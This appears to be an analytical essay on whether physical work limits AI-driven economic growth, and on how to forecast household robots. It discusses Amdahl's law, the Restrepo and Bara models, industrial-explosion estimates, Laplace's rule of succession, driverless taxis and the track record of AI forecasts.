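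This is a good reason to expect better general AI to improve robot control, and the language models of autumn 2026 are consistent with that expectation. But the robot's body would still limit the AI. 1X's robot was slow to load a dishwasher even when a person controlled it.

### Forty days in the laboratory

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 days to develop a new battery material. Its staff spend 60 days reading, designing and analysing, and 40 days mixing, heating and testing samples. If AI makes the cognitive work 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6, but the physical work still takes 40. The whole project takes 40.6 days, so it runs about 2.5 times faster.

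Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *c* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*) times faster.

| Change | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work 10 times faster | 46 | 2.2 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Cognitive work instant | 40 | 2.5 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster, physical work twice as fast | 20.6 | 4.9 |
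| Cognitive work 100 times faster, three quarters of the physical work eliminated | 10.6 | 9.4 |

Once the thinking is 100 times faster, making it instant saves only about half a day, while doubling the speed of the physical work saves 20 days. The example is too pessimistic if a clever AI needs fewer experiments because it can choose better ones.

The same logic applies to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. About 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Improving machines at the same tasks brings limited gains because the tasks not yet automated limit total output. By this reasoning, the gains from an AI that kept improving only at office work would also be limited.

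That limit could still be high. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models AI that does only cognitive work. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower.

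Research contributes surprisingly little to this growth. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because research stays "bottlenecked by physical tasks". Korinek and colleagues say this figure is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

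Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* gives a larger estimate. Automating all remote work would double the size of the economy in its most conservative scenario and multiply it by more than ten in an optimistic one. The higher figure depends on how easily remote work can replace in-person work, which varies, since a website can replace a shop but someone still has to fix a roof in person. Even doubling the economy would be an enormous change, and it would not require robots.

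### Restrepo's model, with and without physical limits

Whether people keep a large share of the income in such an economy depends on what happens to physical work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work. The amount of a task that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power assigned to the task, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every task and that total computing power grows without limit. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need, and he counts the energy as part of *Q*.

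Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless they grow too or become immensely valuable. Food and energy production are likely examples. Other tasks, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, are supplementary, so the economy can grow without more of them. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take over all the bottlenecks, though people may still do some of that work alongside them. Output then grows as fast as computing power. A worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing that would do the same job, so wages stop rising with output. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, even though average wages are higher than before.

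Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about physical work. Bara separates cognitive from physical tasks and supposes that at least one essential physical task has an infinite *α*, so that no amount of computing can replace the people who do it. Output is

*Y* = *A* × *X*<sub>c</sub><sup>1−*β*</sup> × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

where *X*<sub>c</sub> is cognitive work, *X*<sub>p</sub> is physical work, *A* is productivity, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the importance of physical work. In a competitive economy with this formula, each kind of work always earns a fixed share of income. Computers do all the cognitive work and people do the physical work, so labour's share settles at *β* instead of falling to zero.

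If *β* is 0.5, workers keep half of all income however powerful computers become. When computing power grows by 22% a year, output grows by 22% a year in Restrepo's version but by about 10.5% here. Working hours are fixed, so hourly pay rises at the same rate as output.

Bara also gives an example in which physical work is merely very expensive to automate. Computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92 years. Labour's share is 100% at first, about 50% between those two points, and zero at the end.

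These dates are illustrations, and they depend on some extreme choices. Bara's economy has only about half a million full-time workers, and a larger one would take longer to automate. The size of the workforce does not affect the gap between the two dates, which is ln(*α*<sub>p</sub>/*α*<sub>c</sub>)/*g*, where *α*<sub>p</sub> and *α*<sub>c</sub> are the computing costs of physical and cognitive work, and *g* is the continuous growth rate of computing power. But the gap is very sensitive to the other assumptions:

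| Computing cost of physical work relative to cognitive work | Gap if computing power grows 22% a year | Gap if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million times (Bara's example) | 81 years | 23 years |
| 100 times | 23 years | 7 years |

The estimates Bara cites for reasoning and robot control imply a ratio from 100 to 10 million, and the example uses the top of that range. It also keeps both compute requirements constant, so it leaves out better algorithms, which are half of the technical progress in Restrepo's model.

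A more basic problem is that the model measures every obstacle in computing power. Robots also lack durable fingers, a good sense of touch and suitable training data, and faster chips do not directly supply any of these. An infinite computing requirement is a reasonable way to represent a machine that nobody can build yet, but it is harder to defend as a permanent assumption, because human bodies show that the work is physically possible. The model therefore supports the conclusion that people would keep a substantial share of income for as long as the economy needed their physical work. It does not show how long that would be.

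### Can AI get round the lack of hands?

The most direct way to raise physical output without robots is for AI to direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, expect the first big gains in physical production to come this way. An AI could watch a job through a camera, tell the worker what to do next and catch mistakes. The best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as the average, and AI direction might bring most workers close to that level. Better-run firms and more manual workers would add to the gain. Altogether, Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output might rise about tenfold before further growth requires robots.

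Part of this estimate assumes that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. One reader doubted that this could happen quickly, because many former office workers might prefer to live on benefits. Instructions can also help a worker only so much, since the best bricklayers owe part of their advantage to years of practice. Still, AI could direct workers using only a camera and an earpiece, so employers could try it long before robots were ready.

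Another way is to redesign the work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* (2026), Binder asks what labour an economy would need if its main purpose were to build more robots, factories and power plants. He used a US government database of occupations to divide that labour by what a machine would need in order to do it:

| Type of work | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half |
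| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

About half of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially hard because every breakdown is different.

He thinks engineers could avoid much of this difficulty. A robot does not have to grip a drill if the drill is bolted to its arm. Builders can assemble a power room in a factory and deliver it in one piece. If equipment comes in modules that slide onto guide pins and connect themselves, a robot can swap a broken module without feeling around behind a panel. He guesses that today's robots still could not do a few percent of tasks, mainly routing floppy cables and working by touch in places they cannot see.

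The history of automation supports this approach. Dishwashers and welding lines succeeded because engineers changed the job to suit the machine. But Binder's argument is weaker for construction, where he did not assess the tasks one by one, and for old buildings, which were not designed for robots.

The approach also does little for households. Binder's economy does not require waiters, babysitters or carers for the elderly, so it could grow explosively while robots still could not safely help someone out of bed. Household robots could therefore arrive later than forecast even if forecasts of rapid industrial growth came true.

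Binder and the economists who stress bottlenecks use much the same arithmetic. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone could move to that task. This is Amdahl's law with a physical share of 5%. With a share of 33%, output could grow only threefold. They therefore disagree largely about how much of the physical work AI and redesign can remove, and how soon.

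AI could also speed up robot engineering. Models already build simulated scenes for robots to practice in and diagnose failures from video, and Binder expects that an AI operating robots will report their faults and design better ones. In the battery laboratory example, this would shorten the 40 days as well as the 60.

### How fast could robots build robots?

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more robots, which build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later than a similar loop in AI research and to run more slowly, because making a machine takes longer than copying a program. They tentatively estimate that with abundant AI and today's physical technology, the number of self-replicating robots could double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

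They then expect growth to accelerate. If costs fall as they have in other industries, the number of robots might double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings, the first eightfold increase would take three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. As a guide to that limit, Davidson and Hadshar point out that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

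Binder reaches a similar starting speed by another method. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced the human labour in the 2017 tables with the cost of robots and computer chips, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumers.

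In his account, today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot works at human speed and very rarely breaks down, which no general-purpose robot has yet been shown to do.

The one-year estimate applies to an already automated economy. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two to double again.

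Factories are one obstacle to a faster start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year.

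Denain and Rivière conclude that humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Even 10 million robots working around the clock at human speed would do the work of only about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, and billions of people do physical work. The estimate leaves out robots that help build more robots, which would matter more once millions were in use. It also covers only humanoids, although many of the machines in Binder's economy would be arms, cranes and diggers.

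Materials and energy are another obstacle. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers objected that robot factories cannot make robots "out of thin air", and that prices of energy and raw materials would soar. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. This answers the objection about cost, but it doesn't address the time needed to open a new mine, which can be many years.

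Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than its panels can recover the energy used to make them, which takes roughly a year with current technology. Someone else answered that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence on their own. Fruit flies show that something complicated can reproduce quickly, but unlike robots, they do not need a chip factory.

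The hardest obstacle to measure is the time needed to make new machines work. Binder's tables record what industries buy but cannot show how long engineers will spend on a production line that keeps stopping. General Motors struggled with such stoppages for months at Hamtramck. Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but have rarely estimated how difficult particular physical technologies would be to develop.

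A person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, similarly objects that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection seems fair. The tables make it hard to dismiss the idea as physically absurd, but they rest on the assumption that machines can do the work.

### What to look for by 2030

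The two views imply different results for the end of the decade:

| Measure | If physical work holds AI back | If AI can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory science | AI produces ideas much faster than laboratories can test them | Each technician completes far more useful experiments |
| Chip factories and power plants | Construction takes about as long as now | AI-directed crews and prefabrication make it much faster |
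| Factory robots | Engineers still spend weeks preparing a robot for each job | Robots learn most new jobs within hours |
| Humanoid production | About a million a year or fewer, with many used for research and trials | Several million a year, with orders exceeding supply |

The number of humanoids is the easiest to check. Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). A number in the several millions would suggest customers were putting the robots to work, since laboratories and entertainers could not use that many. A low number would be less informative if other kinds of robot were spreading quickly.

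Both sides expect higher pay for builders and electricians, so seeing it would not settle the argument. Korinek and colleagues predict it in an economy where AI does no physical work, and Binder thinks investors would compete for construction workers in the early years of an industrial explosion. The two sides' predictions should differ later, over whether robots start to take over those jobs.

Total output in 2030 is also a poor test of Binder's forecast, because the forecast starts from an AI that can do all remote work and includes several years of construction before the fastest growth. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. If no AI can do all remote work by then, the absence of an industrial explosion will not be evidence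 against Binder's forecast. His argument will be seriously weakened if such an AI exists and new factories still need as many people as before.

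## How much should the record change a forecast made today?

Someone might forecast today that a robot that does most household chores unattended will be on sale within ten years, by the end of 2036. Nobody has sold such a robot in the 76 years since Wiener predicted humanoid servants. Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of failures like this into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

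### Laplace's rule and the starting date

The rule treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success, *p*. Nobody knows *p*, so the forecaster begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. The chance of *N* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> over all those values, which is 1/(*N* + 1). The chance of failing for another *t* years as well is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of *t* more failures after *N* failures:

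(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *t* + 1)

With 76 failures and ten years to go, the chance of still having no robot is 77/87, so the chance of having one is 10/87, or about 11%.

Another forecaster might start counting in 2012, when deep learning took hold, because earlier robots had no good way to recognise household objects. That leaves 14 failures and a chance of 1 − 15/25, or 40%. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* recommends starting when the event becomes much more likely than before, just as nobody would count the years before a building went up when estimating its chance of collapse. Several dates could fit that advice:

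| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance by the end of 2036 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Wiener's forecast | 76 | 11% | 2103 |
| 1961, first industrial robot | 65 | 13% | 2092 |
| 2002, Roomba | 24 | 29% | 2051 |
| 2012, deep learning | 14 | 40% | 2041 |
| 2023, first vision-language-action model | 3 | 71% | 2030 |

The estimate depends mostly on the starting date. Averaging over several plausible dates, as the article suggests, gives 33% for these five, but a forecaster who chose different dates would get a different average.

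The rule is so sensitive because it gives the event a 50% chance in the first year of the count. In 1950 it would have put the chance of a robot servant at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. One remedy is to choose a more sensible first-year chance. If that chance is 1 in *k*, the chance of *t* more failures becomes (*N* + *k* − 1)/(*N* + *k* + *t* − 1).

| First-year chance | Counting from 1950 | Counting from 2012 |
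|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 11% | 40% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 8% |

A low first-year chance makes the starting date matter less, but the forecaster then has to justify that chance. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which applies a similar method to advanced AI, does this using common sense and comparable past cases. A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because there is no clear "first trial". A defender replies that this matters little, but concedes that the first-trial probability and the cases used to choose it largely determine the result.

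Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years. One counts this as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten trials and gets 11/21. For the household robot, counting in decades instead of years leaves the estimate that starts from 1950 at about 10% but cuts the one that starts from 2012 from 40% to 29%. Sevilla and Erdil's alternative gives the same answer in any unit. After *T* years without success, the chance of *t* more years without success is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), so the chance of a robot by the end of 2036 is 12% counting from 1950 and 42% counting from 2012. They warn that this version is also too optimistic when the count is short and there are good reasons to expect a long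 wait, which fairly describes a count that starts in 2023.

### How much is recent evidence worth?

So far the calculation ignores everything robots have learned to do. A forecaster can add that evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the forecast will come true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast will fail. The forecaster converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and a ratio of 3 changes these to 6 to 3, or 67%.

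| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 11% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 57% |
| 3 | 28% | 67% |
| 5 | 39% | 77% |
| 10 | 56% | 87% |

Moving the starting date from 1950 to 2012 has about the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 5.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed six household tasks in February. Laundry folding and tidying were closest to deployment, since robots had done both fairly reliably in unfamiliar homes. Robots were still unreliable at some steps of kitchen cleaning and plant watering. No robot had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad, or taken out the rubbish from start to finish. Since then, general AI models have become much better at controlling robots, though mostly in short tests.

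Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing this much progress by now if the robot will be on sale by 2036, and a 30% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 3. The 30% is a judgement, but it should not be much lower, because good demonstrations often come long before products. For example, a car drove itself near Munich in 1987, but there were still no driverless taxis by 1997.

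The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who starts the count in 2012 because of deep learning has already included it in their starting estimate, and much of the recent progress comes from deep learning. A ratio of 1.5 might be fairer for that forecaster. The two estimates would then move from 11% and 40% to 28% and 50%, which brings them closer together.

### Problems with counting the years

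Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, so each year of failure makes success look less likely. But technology improves, and engineers in 2026 have a better chance than those in 1956. One alternative is to measure effort instead of time. If effort on robots has doubled every ten years since 1950 and keeps doubling, the next decade will contain as much effort as the past 76 years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives about 50%, or 62% counting from 2012. Nobody has measured this effort, and later efforts may achieve less if the easy problems were solved first, but the example shows how much the constant-chance assumption can lower the estimate.

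Forecasters can also go wrong by treating related failures as independent. Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars by major executives, of which 18 were due by the end of 2025. By his scoring, none of those 18 came true. If they were independent trials, Laplace's rule would give the next such promise a 1 in 20 chance. But they all depended on engineers solving much the same problem. If the 18 count as one failure, the chance is 1 in 3. The repeated promises of robot servants are related in the same way, because they all needed a machine that could handle varied objects.

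Famous failures can affect a forecaster's general impression of the record, though they do not affect a count of years. Far more people have heard of robot maids that never arrived than of the UN's fairly accurate 2004 forecast of domestic robot numbers.

The forecast's wording is another problem. "Most household chores" could mean most kinds of chore or most of the hours a household spends on them, and a robot that only cooks and does laundry might meet the second standard but not the first. "Unattended" makes the forecast much harder to fulfil, because it rules out remote operators like those 1X uses for its home robot.

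### Does late mean never?

Driverless taxis are the closest example of a long-promised robot reaching paying customers. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, and Ford's driverless-car venture closed in 2022. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco but suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors disbanded it a year later.

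Yet people in several American cities can now order a ride in a driverless car. By the end of 2025 Waymo was operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Brooks cites estimates that Waymo had about 1,800 cars that August, and puts its annualised revenue at about $350 million. Waymo planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and in August Brooks expected it to succeed. But Waymo cut back its freeway driving in May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to traffic jams that lasted for hours in San Francisco.

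The service still depends on human help, including remote staff who can tell a car to turn left instead of right but do not steer it. The companies do not publish how often these staff step in, but Brooks reports a common belief that they do so every few miles. He once had to walk towards a Waymo three times to keep it from squeezing past a lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out. The car eventually turned round, and he inferred that a person had told it where to go.

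In the 2010s, a "self-driving car" usually meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere without help. It now usually means a taxi that works within a chosen area and can call a person when it gets stuck. The executives' forecasts are still unfulfilled under the earlier definition. Driverless taxis meet the later one, though they arrived much later than Musk expected.

The change in definition also affects the sceptics' scores. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked like one, eight years early, but he did not count it because people were helping the cars and the choice of stopping places was still limited. In 2026 he relaxed the rule on human help for another prediction, that such services would not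 reach 50 cities before 2028. That prediction looks safe under either rule, but if he relaxed the rule for the first prediction too, he would probably have to mark it wrong.

A household robot might follow the same path. The first useful one could do fewer chores than promised, work only in suitable homes and call a remote operator several times a day. Customers might be happy with it, even though the forecast of a robot that works unattended would not yet have come true.

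The comparison between driverless cars and household robots has limits. Driving is dangerous, but a car avoids touching things, while a household robot has to touch almost everything. Brooks adds that a car has three main controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid has about 80 joints. Driverless taxis are also a convenient example for optimists because they arrived, and flying cars are a less encouraging one. The term "flying car" originally meant a vehicle that could both drive and fly. Companies now use it for electric helicopters that cannot drive, and even those were not in commercial service by August 2026.

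### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI on digital tasks have mostly been wrong in the opposite direction, predicting slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events). Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

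| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
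| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher in a 2024 survey) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months. Musk's promises about Optimus have a much worse record.

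Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. On the kind of curve that test scores often follow, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains may come shortly before large ones. Likewise, a robot that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard set of chores may be improving faster than it seems, although it would still be useless to a household.

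Todd's results cover only 18 months, and the rows of the table are not independent, because most of them reflect the same improvements in AI. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or total output. Companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology, even when it doesn't involve robots.

The record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By mid-August it had settled five and marked four of those as missed, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd relied largely on surveys, where ordinary answers count as much as dramatic ones. Surveys are probably a better guide to what informed people expected, while the ledger is more useful for judging whether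 a bold claim in the news will come true on time.

### One reference class or two?

The case for a single reference class is that robots increasingly run on the same technology as other AI. General language models overtook specialised robot models in several tests this autumn, so forecasters who treat robots only as hardware may miss the next jump. The 1964 forecasts of a fluent translator and of robot servants were also too early by similar amounts. But in a single class, errors in opposite directions cancel out. The RAND panel's date for robot services passed 38 years ago, while the AI researchers' date for a major mathematical result was about 28 years too late. On average these forecasts were five years too early, but adding five years to each would have made the mathematics forecast worse and barely improved the robot one.

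Using two classes, one for robots and one for computing, avoids this problem. The RAND and Albright comparisons give some support for this split, and the 2016 survey gives more, because the same researchers expected laundry too early and mathematics much too late. A forecaster using two classes would move robot dates later and dates for purely digital tasks earlier. But it can be hard to decide which class a forecast belongs in. A driverless taxi could go in either, depending on which part a forecaster thinks is hard. It is a physical machine, but carmakers already knew how to build reliable cars, and much of the delay came from perception and judgement.

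It is usually better to split such a forecast into its digital and physical parts, and use the most relevant record for each. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met:

| Condition to be met by the end of 2036 | Most relevant record | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI can direct most chores in an unfamiliar home | Recent AI forecasts, often too slow | 85% |
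| Hands and other parts are capable and durable enough | Robot hardware, slow to improve | 60% |
| The robot is safe and reliable without an operator | Driverless taxis, late and still supported by people | 65% |
| A company puts it on sale | Consumer products | 90% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 30%. Making the AI certain to succeed raises the result only to 35%, while raising the hardware's chance of success from 60% to 90% brings it to 45%. Someone who accepts these numbers should therefore pay more attention to a durable robot hand than to another high score on a reasoning test. A forecast that AI will prove a theorem or write a program depends only on the first kind of condition, so the history of robot servants should hardly affect it.

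Splitting a forecast into a long enough list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. Four steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 41%, and eight have 17%. Success at one step can also make later steps more likely. For example, AI good enough to run a household might design better robot hands and find faults in testing. A forecaster who multiplied separate estimates without allowing for this would probably be too pessimistic.

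### What forecasting sites expect

Forecasters on public sites are more optimistic than these calculations, though the questions they answer are somewhat different. In October 2025, 53 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of August 2032 for "a reliable and general household robot", with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. If that range covers the middle half of their forecasts, as is usual on the site, they put the chance of such a robot by the end of 2036 at roughly 70%. A forecaster starting from Laplace's 11% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18 to reach 70%, while one starting from 40% would need a ratio of 3.5.

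Part of the gap comes from the word "developed". On the prediction market Manifold, a trader in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* points out that a single robot would count, and that its makers could use enormous computing power to run it. Such a robot might be years from going on sale. The market's estimated chance of success before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December. One of the five years had passed without the robot, but at a constant yearly chance that alone would have lowered the estimate only to about 59%, so traders also seem to have become more sceptical.

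Opinion moved the other way on an easier question. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The estimate rose from about 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The headline question doesn't require the robot to be reliable or to work unattended.

Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) put sales of humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031 at 3.47 million, based on forecasts from only 23 people. That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 18,000 humanoids that makers shipped for all purposes in 2025.

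The most cautious estimate is for a single chore, changing a baby's nappy. In Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), the 18 forecasters expected the public to be able to buy a robot that does this reliably, safely and without help in July 2041. That is nine years later than the site's date for a general household robot.
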